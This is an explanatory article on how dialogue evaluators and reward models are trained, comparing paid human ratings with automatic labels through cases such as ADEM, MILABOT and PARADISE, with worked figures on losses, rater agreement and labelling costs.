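# Paid human ratings and automatic labels for training dialogue evaluators: cost, reliability and results

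## What a dialogue evaluator learns from, and where its labels come from

A dialogue evaluator is a model that scores the quality of a candidate reply, given the conversation so far. Chatbot developers use evaluators to compare versions of a system without waiting for people to read thousands of replies. An evaluator is called a reward model when its score is used to train another model or to pick the best of several drafts from that model. Evaluators learn from labelled examples. The labels can come from people paid to read and judge replies, or from an automatic procedure that labels examples without anyone judging them individually. Whether automatic labels can replace human ones depends on what each kind measures.

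### Why there is no answer key

Some language tasks have something close to an answer key. In machine translation, developers have long relied on BLEU, a formula that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. BLEU works tolerably well for translation because a sentence has few reasonable translations, and they tend to be similar.

BLEU scores can be misleading for conversation, as *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) shows with an example. One speaker asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other proposes a movie. The reference reply is "Yeah, the film about Turing looks great!" A chatbot offers "Nah, let's do something active," which makes sense but gets a very low BLEU score because it shares no words with the reference. If the conversation had instead opened with a question about good movies the other person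 had heard of recently, the reference would still fit and the chatbot's reply would not. The chatbot's reply would nevertheless get the same BLEU score, because the formula ignores the conversation.

Lowe and colleagues found many cases like this. They collected 237 replies that people had rated 4 or 5 out of 5. They rescaled BLEU and ROUGE, a similar overlap measure from summarisation, to the same range. Of the 237 replies, 147 scored 2 or less on both measures.

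Collecting more reference replies helps overlap measures only to a degree. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, had annotators write five extra replies for each of about 19,000 conversations. Overlap measures improved with the extra references but still separated suitable from unsuitable replies poorly. Their example suggests that this is because a message can have too many acceptable replies to list. Someone who says "I like dancing and swimming, what about you?" may hear that the other person paints, is too busy for hobbies at the moment, or any number of other things. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, consider it infeasible to collect enough references to cover the possible replies. This has led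 to interest in models that score a reply directly from the conversation.

### Three label formats and their losses

Most current reward models are language models with one part replaced. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual design adds a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which measures how far the output is from matching the label. The type of label determines the form of the loss (logarithms below are natural).

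**A score.** A rater gives the reply, say, 4 out of 5. With *s* for the evaluator's score and *h* for the human one, the squared error is

loss = (s − h)²

Lowe and colleagues trained their evaluator, ADEM, to minimize the squared error between its predictions and human ratings. If the human rating is 4, a prediction of 3 has a squared error of 1 and a prediction of 2 has a squared error of 4. If raters split evenly between 2 and 4, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 3, even though no rater gave a 3.

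**Good or bad.** The label *y* is 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one, and the evaluator outputs a probability *p* that the reply is good. The cross-entropy is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A reply labelled good costs 0.11 if the evaluator gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1.

**A preference pair.** The label marks one of two replies to the same conversation as better. The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. With s₊ for the score of the better reply and s₋ for the score of the other,

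loss = −log σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the evaluator gives 1.5 to the reply the rater preferred and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1, so the evaluator assigns a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 to the rater's choice, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

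The loss for a pair of replies depends only on the difference between their scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. An evaluator trained on pairs can therefore rank replies to a conversation, but its raw score does not show whether any of them is acceptable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, sets a zero point by shifting all scores so that replies written by its labellers average 0.

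Some pairs also change the evaluator more than others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says the correction from each pair is proportional to 1 − σ(d), where *d* is the difference in scores. When the scores agree with the label by a difference of 4, the factor is 0.02, so the evaluator barely changes. The factor is 0.5 at a tie and 0.98 when the scores contradict the label by 4. This is efficient when the labels are right, but a wrong label produces a nearly full correction in the wrong direction if the evaluator had ranked the pair correctly by a wide margin. That matters a good deal for automatic labels.

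The formats can be converted into one another, with some loss of information. The RLHF textbook describes the common practice of turning ratings on a 1-to-5 scale into pairs, which discards how much better the preferred reply was. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily because they reuse the same replies, and the reward model overfitted when its developers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent.

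### How to tell whether scores agree

Researchers usually test an evaluator by correlating its scores with human ratings of the same replies. A coefficient between −1 and +1 expresses how closely the two sets of scores are related. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020), which covers natural language generation (NLG), describes the common coefficients. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how nearly they fall on a straight line. Spearman correlation replaces the scores with their ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two sets order the replies.

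Suppose people rate five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an evaluator scores them 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the evaluator ranks the replies in the same order as people do. The Pearson correlation is only 0.74 because the last score is far above the line through the other four. Spearman is more relevant for choosing the best of several replies.

It also matters whether the correlation is computed over single replies or over each system's average scores. Averages are less noisy, but there are fewer of them. Lowe and colleagues compared four sources of replies, and BLEU's correlation across those four averages was 0.31 when it counted sequences of up to two words and −0.54 when it counted sequences of up to four, neither of which is distinguishable from chance.

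A coefficient of 1 is not a realistic target either, because people don't agree that well with one another. In *RUBER*, Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) had nine volunteers rate replies as 0, 1 or 2. The volunteers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.50 on average. An evaluator that reaches 0.45 on such data does about as well as another volunteer would.

For labels that are categories, the simplest measure of agreement between raters is the share of cases in which they give the same label. This raw agreement flatters raters when one label dominates. Imagine two people who each call 90 of 100 replies good and 10 bad. If they assigned those labels blindly, they would still agree on 82% of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

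kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 84%, these two raters score (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.11, which is barely better than blind labelling. Two raters who each split their labels evenly would agree 50% of the time by chance, so the same 84% gives them a score of 0.68.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people comparing chatbot answers agreed on 80% of cases, with a kappa of 0.58, while two language models making similar comparisons agreed on 84%, with a kappa of only 0.44. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 52% for the people and 71% for the models. The models' verdicts leaned more heavily to one side, so chance could account for more of their agreement.

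Agreement between raters also depends on the question. When Lowe and colleagues asked for the overall quality of a reply, median kappa was 0.63, after they had removed raters who agreed poorly with the rest. It was 0.05 when they asked how much background knowledge a conversation required, so an evaluator trained on those answers would have had almost nothing consistent to learn.

### Six sources of labels

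Any of the losses above will run on labels from any source. What changes is the fact that the label reports.

| Source | How the label comes about | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | A person reads the conversation and scores a reply, or picks the better of two | How good the reply seemed to that person, under the instructions given |
| Random negatives | A program takes a reply from another conversation and marks it bad; the original reply counts as good | Which conversation the reply came from |
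| Hard negatives | A person or a model writes a reply that shares words or topic with the conversation but does not suit it | That the writer had the task of producing an unsuitable reply |
| User behaviour | A program counts votes or follow-up replies on a public site | What readers did after seeing the reply |
| Weakened answers | A program spoils a good reply, for instance by dropping or shuffling words, and marks the copy as worse | Which of the two texts the program spoiled |
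| Judge models | A language model, prompted with instructions, scores a reply or picks the better of two | Which verdict that model gave under that prompt |

The line between human and automatic labels is not always clear. One conversation in the dataset by Sai and colleagues is about doing 30 push-ups a minute, and a hard negative for it is "Push up the window and look out for a minute". A person wrote that reply on request and two more people checked that it was unsuitable, so the label is based on human judgement even though nobody rated the reply on a scale. If a model writes the hard negative and nobody checks it, the label is based only on the prompt that asked for an unsuitable reply.

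Labels can also come from the behaviour of very large numbers of users, though these users weren't asked to judge quality. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses votes and replies on Reddit. Gao, Zhang and colleagues point out that a dull comment in a popular thread can collect more votes than an interesting one in a quiet thread, and that early comments do better than late ones. They therefore compared only replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, which removes much of the distortion from timing and popularity. Banerjee and colleagues note that humour and conformity with the community's norms also raise Reddit scores, and this method cannot correct for that.

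Judge models imitate paid raters most closely, because they are prompted for a verdict on quality. In Banerjee and colleagues' procedure, a model reads a conversation with two candidate replies and votes 32 times, with the order of the replies shuffled between votes, and the majority decides. On the helpfulness data, an average of 92% of the votes matched the majority, which is evidence that the verdicts are stable. A judge that consistently favored the wrong qualities would be just as stable, so they separately compared a judge model's verdicts with people's.

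### Perceived quality and its stand-ins

A human rater reads a reply and judges how good it is, but the rating records perceived quality, which may differ from actual quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference labels as judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and warns that a rater may reward a confident but wrong answer. The InstructGPT paper adds that its labellers did not write the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted.

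Most automatic labels record a proxy that tends to correlate with quality. The clearest example is the random negative, a reply taken from another conversation and labelled bad. The label depends only on which conversation the reply came from, so a rude or empty reply counts as good if someone really sent it there, and a borrowed reply counts as bad even if it happens to fit, which makes it a false negative.

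An evaluator trained on such labels learns how specific a reply is to its conversation. Suppose half the training examples are original replies, half are random ones, and the loss is cross-entropy. With unlimited data, the probability that minimises the loss is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is how often the reply follows this conversation and *b* is how often it appears across all conversations. A reply that is a hundred times more common after this conversation than across all conversations gets 0.99. "I'm not sure", if it is equally common everywhere, gets 0.5 even when it is a good reply. Specificity overlaps with quality, since irrelevant replies score low, but the two are different, and more data of the same kind would only make the estimate of specificity more precise.

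Human and automatic labels also differ in their errors. One rater's slip or passing mood is largely random, so it averages out across several raters, though a bias they all share, such as a preference for confident answers, remains. More examples do not narrow the gap between an automatic label and perceived quality, because the labeling procedure repeats the same error in every example.

Only human ratings can show how wide that gap is for a given evaluator. Tao and colleagues trained RUBER's neural scorer on 1.4 million examples from a Chinese forum without any "labels of human satisfaction", but they still needed the nine volunteers' ratings to test its scores.

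## Training an evaluator on paid ratings

The most direct way to build a dialogue evaluator is to pay people to rate replies and train a model to predict the ratings. ADEM, published in 2017, is the best example to study because Lowe and colleagues documented each step of its construction, and later attacks on it help show which of its faults come from the ratings and which come from the model.

### How ADEM works

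Lowe and colleagues wanted ratings of bad replies as well as good ones, so they took replies from four sources for each of 1,026 Twitter conversations. One program retrieved an existing message by matching words, giving rare words more weight. A neural network called the Dual Encoder also retrieved an existing message, and another network, HRED, generated a new one. The fourth source was a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, who read the conversation and wrote a new reply. The reference reply was the message that actually came next on Twitter.

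Other Mechanical Turk workers then rated the overall quality of the replies from 1 to 5. Each worker read 50 conversations with four replies each. Lowe and colleagues bought only one rating per reply so that a fixed budget would cover as many replies as possible. Of the 4,104 rated replies, they used 2,872 to train ADEM, 616 to tune it and 616 to test it. The test replies came from conversations not used in training.

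To score a reply, ADEM first turns three texts into vectors, or lists of numbers: the conversation (**c**), the reference reply (**r**) and the candidate reply (**r̂**). It then computes

score = (**c**ᵀM**r̂** + **r**ᵀN**r̂** − α) / β

The first term measures how well the candidate fits the conversation, and the second measures how close it is to the reference. The matrices M and N start as identity matrices, so each term is initially a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Training adjusts M and N to bring the scores as close as possible to the human ratings. The constants α and β bring the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5.

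Ratings are expensive, so Lowe and colleagues trained the encoder, the part that turns text into vectors, without them. They trained it as part of a chatbot that learned to predict the next message in a conversation, which requires only a large set of conversations. They then compressed its vectors from 2,000 numbers to 50. This reduced the matrices M and N to 2,500 entries each, so they had only 5,000 numbers to learn from the 2,872 ratings. They also penalized large values to limit overfitting.

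On the test replies, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with the human ratings, compared with 0.120 for BLEU counting sequences of up to two words. Before M and N were trained on the ratings, the same vectors gave a correlation of about zero. ADEM also has the advantage of a reference reply, which most dialogue evaluators lack. A version that compared the candidate only with the conversation had a correlation of 0.363.

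### What more ratings bought

Lowe and colleagues also trained ADEM on smaller shares of the data. In these runs, training on the full data gave 0.395, slightly below the main result.

| Share of training data | Number of ratings | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 144 | 0.161 |
| 10% | 287 | 0.265 |
| 25% | 718 | 0.331 |
| 50% | 1,436 | 0.391 |
| 75% | 2,154 | 0.393 |
| 100% | 2,872 | 0.395 |

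The first 1,436 ratings accounted for nearly all of the model's correlation, and the next 1,436 raised it by only 0.004. More ratings of the same kind would probably have improved this model little, though a better model might have learned more from them. The choice of encoder, for example, made a large difference. When Lowe and colleagues used an encoder that other researchers had trained to predict hashtags, the same ratings produced a correlation of only 0.287.

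ADEM's results also depended on which replies the workers had rated. It reached a correlation of 0.384 on the full test set when a random quarter of the training data was removed, but only 0.298 when the quarter removed was the replies people had written for the dataset. The number of ratings was the same in both cases.

Scoring a new chatbot is harder, because the training data contain no replies from it. Lowe and colleagues simulated this by leaving one source of replies out of training at a time and testing ADEM on that source alone. The correlations averaged 0.130, and the correlation for the Dual Encoder was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some drop is to be expected, because replies from a single source vary less in quality. Even so, an evaluator with a correlation of 0.13 is of little use for picking the better of two replies from a new system.

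### Where ADEM breaks

ADEM's scores are too close to the middle of the scale. In one test conversation, someone who has just beaten a video game accepts the offer of a cookie and is told to "come get it". A rater gave the reply "no way man." a 5 and the reply "i'm going to go to the mall." a 1. ADEM scored them 3.4 and 2.9.

Lowe and colleagues attribute the narrow spread of predictions to training with squared error, which is lowest for guesses near the average when the model cannot tell good replies from bad ones. The standard deviation of the best possible predictions equals the standard deviation of the ratings multiplied by the correlation between predictions and ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the correlation is 0.44, the predictions should have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

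Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, found the scores packed even more tightly. They ran ADEM on Twitter conversations whose real replies had averaged at least 4 out of 5 with three human raters. ADEM gave those replies an average of 2.75, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Then they began to spoil the replies:

- With the word order reversed, the average was still 2.75.
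- With everything but the nouns deleted, it was 2.73.
- When the "reply" simply repeated the conversation, it rose to 3.03.
- When the reply to every conversation was "fantastic! how are you?", it rose to 3.18.

The narrow range of scores would not matter much for ranking replies alone, because correlation does not depend on how widely the scores are spread. ADEM's failure on reversed sentences is more serious, because on average it rated the gibberish as highly as the originals.

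Sai and colleagues trace the problem to the scoring formula. For a given conversation and reference, everything in the formula is fixed except the candidate reply's vector, so the score is a linear function of that vector. If a bad reply's vector lies halfway between those of two good replies, its score must fall halfway between theirs, whatever the values of M and N. They also found that the vectors of 200,000 replies mostly pointed in similar directions, which gives the formula little basis for telling replies apart.

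The formula and the fixed encoder are weaknesses of the model that more ratings would not have corrected. The reversed sentences also reveal a gap in the data. Any rater would have scored them low, but none of ADEM's four sources of replies deliberately produced scrambled text, so the model could learn little about it from the ratings. Ten times as many ratings of replies from the same sources would not have filled that gap.

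Some of an evaluator's faults come from the ratings. With one rating per reply, a careless or eccentric judgement goes into the training data unchecked. Lowe and colleagues found that one reply had received a 4 despite having no apparent connection to its conversation. Collecting several ratings per reply would average out much of this noise, but the same number of ratings would cover fewer replies. Averaging would not remove preferences that raters share. People tend to give generic replies high scores because they suit so many conversations, and a model that learned perfectly from the ratings would have the same preference.

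### Larger collections

A much larger collection of ratings came out of the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams building chatbots for its Alexa devices. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes one entry, MILABOT. At each turn, separate programs proposed replies, and a scoring model chose one. MILABOT had 22 of these programs, according to *The Bottleneck Simulator* (2018), a later paper that uses the same ratings.

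The MILABOT team trained its scoring model on ratings from Mechanical Turk workers. The workers read conversations between Alexa users and early versions of the system, each shown with four candidate replies, and scored every reply from 1 to 5. This produced 199,678 labels. The team used 137,549 of them for training, about 48 times as many as ADEM had.

Like Lowe and colleagues, the team noticed that workers overrated generic replies, so they lowered some of the ratings. For four programs that mostly produced such replies, they changed every 5 to a 4. They also took a point off any reply made up entirely of very common words such as "the" and "is".

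MILABOT's scoring model is trained with cross-entropy to predict a probability for each of the five ratings. This lets it distinguish a reply that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the raters love and half hate. But the final score is the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities, so both replies can still score 3.

MILABOT's model reached a Pearson correlation of 0.40 on the test labels, about what ADEM achieved with a small fraction of the data. The results are only loosely comparable because MILABOT's model was not given a reference reply and the conversations were different. It also had to score replies in under 150 milliseconds, so it used 1,458 precomputed features, such as whether the reply shared a word with the user's last message.

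In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Cohen, Ryu and colleagues at Google found a way to get many more labels from each conversation. Their system talks about animals in the Google Assistant and assembles each reply from one to four short utterances, such as a fact, a sound or a quiz question. For each utterance, several content sources together propose up to 30 candidates, and a selection model picks one.

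A dozen evaluators talked to the system. When a conversation ended or went badly wrong, they rated both the candidate utterances the system had used and the ones it had rejected. The scale ran from −3 to 7 with no zero, and negative scores were for candidates that ignored a question, repeated something or did not fit the context.

The evaluators produced about 20,000 conversations, with an average of three system replies in each. The published totals imply about 2.5 utterances per reply and 10 rated candidates per utterance, so

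20,000 × 3 × 2.5 × 10 = 1.5 million labelled examples.

If the evaluators had rated only the utterances that the system used, they would have produced about 150,000 ratings. Rating the rejected utterances too takes little extra work, because the evaluator already knows the conversation and needs to read only one more short text for each label. It also gives the selection model examples of what to avoid. But the 1.5 million examples are less varied than their number might suggest, because each conversation supplies about 75 of them and they all reflect the tastes of the same twelve people.

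### Do paid raters predict what users think?

MILABOT and the Google system were both later tested with real users, which checked the paid ratings in a way that a correlation with more paid ratings cannot.

The MILABOT team compared their scoring model with a simple rule that used one particular program's reply whenever it was available and another's when it wasn't. Crowd workers' ratings averaged 2.63 for the replies the model chose and 2.25 for the rule's. The team then randomly assigned Alexa users to different versions and asked them to rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5. With about 200 users per version, the model scored 2.80 and the rule 2.86. The margin of error was about 0.2 on each score, so the rule may not have been better, but the model no longer had a clear lead.

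*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* describes training on crowd labels as a trade-off between bias and variance. The labels were plentiful and attached to individual replies, but they did not measure satisfaction with a whole conversation. A reply such as "tell me more" may deserve a rating of 4 the first time but annoy the user by the fifth.

The users' own scores measured satisfaction directly, but they were scarce and noisy. The team trained a reward model on 3,255 user-scored conversations, and its predictions had a Spearman correlation of only 0.19 with other users' scores. A score could depend on speech recognition errors, the user's mood or a single misunderstanding at the end. Many users also left without giving a score, and the team suspected that they were often dissatisfied.

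A third version learned from simulated conversations, with the predicted crowd rating as the reward for each reply, so it could take later turns into account. It scored 3.15 with users, significantly better than every other version in that test, so the crowd labels did contain useful information for whole conversations. In two later tests against one of its rivals, it scored slightly lower and then slightly higher, but neither difference was significant.

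The Google evaluators talked to the system themselves, but they predicted users' reactions no better than MILABOT's crowd workers, who only read the conversations. Cohen and colleagues had evaluators rate 200 conversations with each of several versions of the system. A cautious version that rarely changed the subject got the highest average rating, 6.53, and a version that often suggested another animal or activity got the lowest, 5.17.

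The order was reversed among Google Assistant users. The adventurous version's conversations were 30% longer than the existing system's, with 32% more explicit praise or thanks and 18% less negative feedback. The cautious version's conversations were about as long as the existing system's, with 27% more negative feedback.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that variability in the evaluators' ratings may partly explain the gap of 1.36 points. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since that gap is large for averages over 200 conversations. They also suggest, more convincingly, that evaluators tend to judge a conversation reply by reply and may dutifully continue when a user would get bored and leave.

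### Participants and observers

The idea of learning an evaluator from the people who took part in the conversation is older than ADEM. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed it for spoken systems that perform a task, such as finding a train. Users rate their satisfaction after a conversation, and a linear regression then finds the weights that best predict their ratings from things a developer can measure:

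satisfaction ≈ w₀ × task success − w₁ × cost₁ − w₂ × cost₂ − …

The measures counted against a system can include the length of the conversation or the number of corrections. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical results for two timetable systems. One checks every detail with the user, needs 23 utterances for a sample request and achieves a kappa of 0.78 for agreement between the details it was meant to exchange and the ones it did. The other needs only 10 utterances but achieves a kappa of 0.56. Which system is better depends on how much users mind a long conversation compared with a wrong train, which the weights estimate.

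*Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applies the method to a real system called TOOT and finds that speech recognition accuracy best predicted satisfaction, followed by task success and elapsed time. The weights do not always carry over to other people. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that a model trained on conversations with novice users could not predict experienced users' scores.

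Ratings from participants are more expensive than ratings from observers, who can read a finished transcript. Whether observers are an adequate substitute seems to depend on the question. Mehri and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Kallirroi Georgila and colleagues that used a smart-home assistant operated by a hidden person. Participants rated the assistant on seven aspects, and observers rated the same conversations from transcripts. Observers also rated simulated conversations with no human user.

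The researchers trained prediction models on each set of ratings and tested all of them against participants' ratings of other conversations. The results suggested that training on observers' ratings of simulated conversations could be enough for predicting intelligence, naturalness and overall quality. This finding did not cover the other four aspects, which were personality, friendliness, enjoyment and willingness to recommend the system. It makes sense that an observer would find it easier to judge whether an assistant sounded intelligent than whether somebody else enjoyed talking to it.

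Users' own ratings remain hard to predict even with newer models and more data. In *Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Real Conversations* (2026), Conforto-López, Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues used about 13,000 conversations from a later Alexa Prize competition, each rated from 1 to 5 by its user. They held back about 1,300 for the final test.

The researchers started with Panel of Experts, an evaluator that others had trained on five public collections of conversations. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.05 with the users' ratings. They then trained it further on the Alexa ratings. Since users had rated only whole conversations, the researchers gave every reply in a conversation the same rating for training, then averaged the evaluator's scores over the conversation. These labels are crude, because a good reply in a bad conversation counts as bad, but the further training still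 raised the correlation to a modest 0.325.

A much simpler model did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.308. It used the length of the conversation and six yes-or-no features, such as whether the user seemed angry or the conversation was going in circles. These features are similar to the costs in PARADISE. Combining the simple features, the retrained evaluator and a language model trained on the same ratings reached 0.404, the best result in the study. That accounts for only about 16% of the variation in users' ratings (0.404²).

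Conforto-López and colleagues note that this result is competitive with that of an earlier model trained on ten times as many conversations, although differences in the data rule out a direct comparison. Any evaluator that reads only the transcript may be unable to predict much of the remaining variation in ratings, because two users can have nearly the same conversation and rate it differently if one of them expected more.

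### From scores to comparisons

Some of the noise in ratings comes from how raters use the scale. Suppose one rater gives two replies a 4 and a 3, and a stricter rater gives the same replies a 3 and a 2. They agree about which reply is better, but a model trained with squared error will still be fitted to the difference in their scores. Mehri and colleagues cite several experiments in which people agreed more when they ranked replies or judged them relative to one another than when they scored each one separately.

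Developers of reward models moved from scores to comparisons. MILABOT's workers saw four candidate replies side by side but gave each one a score, and the model learned to predict the scores. By 2022, OpenAI's labellers were ranking replies for InstructGPT, and the reward model learned only which reply in each pair they preferred. This removes the differences between strict and lenient raters, but they still judge single replies, and liking a reply is different from enjoying the whole conversation.

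## What human labels cost in money and time, and how reliable they are

Human labels are expensive enough to affect how people build evaluators. ADEM, for example, used only one rating per reply. Developers can estimate the price of a set of labels from a few quantities, but how many labels they need depends on how reliable each one is.

### A formula for the cost

The raters' time is the starting point:

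pay = items × raters per item × minutes per rating ÷ 60 × hourly pay

Suppose a developer wants labels for 100,000 preference pairs. If three people judge each pair, each judgement takes one minute, and raters earn $15 an hour, the work takes 5,000 hours and costs $75,000. That is 25 cents per judgement, or 75 cents per pair. Twenty raters working 30 hours a week would finish in a little over eight weeks.

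Projects also pay for work that never becomes a label. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used 3,600 ratings, four for each of 900 texts, but collected 4,440 including quality checks, or 23% more. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, rejected 10% of the tasks crowd workers submitted and had to collect those labels again. Crowdsourcing sites also charge a fee on top of workers' pay.

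Suppose that checks add 20%, the developer pays for a tenth of the work and then discards it, and the site charges 30%. The total becomes

$75,000 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 × 1.3 = $130,000

The same twenty raters now need 11 weeks. Recruiting and screening raters costs extra, as does writing the instructions. These costs change little with the number of pairs, so they make up a larger share of the total in small projects.

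The time each rating takes is easy to underestimate. Siro and colleagues paid $0.40 per rating, or about $14 an hour, so a rating took about 1.7 minutes. Their raters judged film recommendations in conversations of only about 150 words, though they also had to answer attention-check questions. At $0.40 per judgement, the 300,000 judgements in the example would cost $120,000 before overheads. Longer replies take more time, because a rater needs over two minutes just to read two 300-word answers at a normal pace, before comparing them.

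### What two large projects paid

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the few large projects with a published cost. Anthropic paid 324 crowd workers to try to make chatbots say harmful things, a practice called red teaming. The workers held 38,961 conversations between November 2021 and June 2022 and earned at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.54 per conversation.

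At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. A four-turn conversation therefore gave four preference pairs at a little under 40 cents each, and that price included the worker's messages. Some of these choices went into training a reward model.

Banerjee and colleagues use the same $60,000 to estimate what human preference data would cost today. They divide it by the number of conversations, which gives $1.30 to $1.55 per sample depending on the count used, and choose $1.30. They apply this price to several datasets, including HelpSteer3, Nvidia's published collection of human preferences. They present it as what a developer might plausibly pay for similar data now, not as what Nvidia spent.

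The estimate is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it depends on a single project with an unusual task. Red teamers had to invent an attack and carry on a conversation, which takes longer than judging a finished pair, and each conversation could supply more than one pair. The $130,000 in the worked example also comes to $1.30 per pair, but the match is a coincidence because that price covers three people's judgements.

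Rater pay was also a small part of Anthropic's costs. Ganguli and colleagues say that engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold, to $600,000 or more. Automatic labels would not have saved most of that, because the project would still have needed engineers to build the system and models to write the replies.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report lower prices for a different job, checking preference pairs that mostly came from public datasets. Each pair took annotators at Skywork AI, a Chinese company, between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for roughly nine months.

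Nine months is about 39 weeks, so these figures imply 78,000 to 117,000 pairs, at a total cost of between $8,000 and $82,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues say they fully verified "fewer than 500K" pairs. Both statements can be true, but checking 500,000 pairs at that pace would have taken more than three years, so the actual number was probably closer to 100,000.

The project took nine months, longer than the annotators' hours can explain. Even at the maximum of five minutes per pair, 3,000 pairs take 250 hours, or about 13 hours a week for each of 19 people. But the team worked in rounds, retraining its reward model after each one to choose which pairs to check next. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay, so a company that had to hire everyone would probably have spent more.

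### How many raters each reply needs

A cheap label has little value if it mostly reflects who gave it. The reliability of a rating is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. If two people's ratings of the same replies correlate at 0.5, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.5, so about half of the variation is noise. Ratings from the volunteers who tested RUBER correlated at about this level.

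The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much averaging helps. It gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings when a single rating has reliability *r*:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, three raters give a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and five give 2.5 / 3 = 0.83. The table shows the results for a budget of $75,000 at 25 cents per rating.

| Raters per reply | Replies rated | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
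|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 33,333 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column is the square root of the reliability. It shows the correlation an evaluator would have with the ratings if it knew the true quality of every reply. With one rating per reply, that correlation is only 0.71. ADEM's correlation with the ratings in its test set was 0.436. If those ratings had a reliability of 0.5, ADEM's correlation with perfectly reliable ratings would be about 0.436 / 0.71, or 0.62.

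The first extra raters improve reliability most. Going from one rater to three raises it by 0.25, while going from five to nine raises it by only 0.07 and nearly halves the number of replies the same budget covers. For training, it is often better to buy one rating for each of many replies, because some of the noise averages out across similar replies. A test set needs several ratings for at least some of its replies. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a low correlation is due to the evaluator or the ratings.

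A similar calculation works for preference pairs. Banerjee and colleagues cite agreement of only 63% for the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. Let *p* be the probability that a rater picks the reply that most people would prefer. Two raters agree when both pick that reply or both pick the other one, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 63% gives a *p* of about 0.76, so nearly one in four labels from a single rater would be wrong. A majority of three raters would be right 85% of the time, and a majority of five 90%. These figures assume that every pair is equally hard. Real data contain near-ties, for which a fourth or fifth opinion adds little, and obvious cases, for which one rater is enough. A developer can save money by starting with two raters and hiring a third only when they disagree.

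The rating scale also affects agreement. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of the attacks in 1,000 of the red-team conversations, on a scale from 0 to 4, and compared their ratings with those of the workers who had carried out the attacks. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. But the simpler scale doesn't distinguish a mild success from a complete one.

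### Paying for more careful labels

A developer can also spend the money on improving each judgement. To compare three ways of checking pairs, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the results of each. The model initially averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks.

The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two replies, and to 72.1 when they also had a description of what a good reply to that particular message should contain. It reached 74.2 with the full procedure, which let them use search engines and language models to check facts and run code.

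Each method used a different set of pairs. Liu and colleagues had checked beforehand that the sets were similar, and models trained on them differed by at most 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from the quickest method is within that range, so it doesn't mean much, but the 3.2-point gain from the most careful method is well above it.

People working without language models matched the carefully verified labels only 81% of the time on questions with an objective answer, and 76% of the time on more subjective ones. Many of the pairs concerned facts, mathematics or code, and a rater who cannot run a program or look up a date has to guess.

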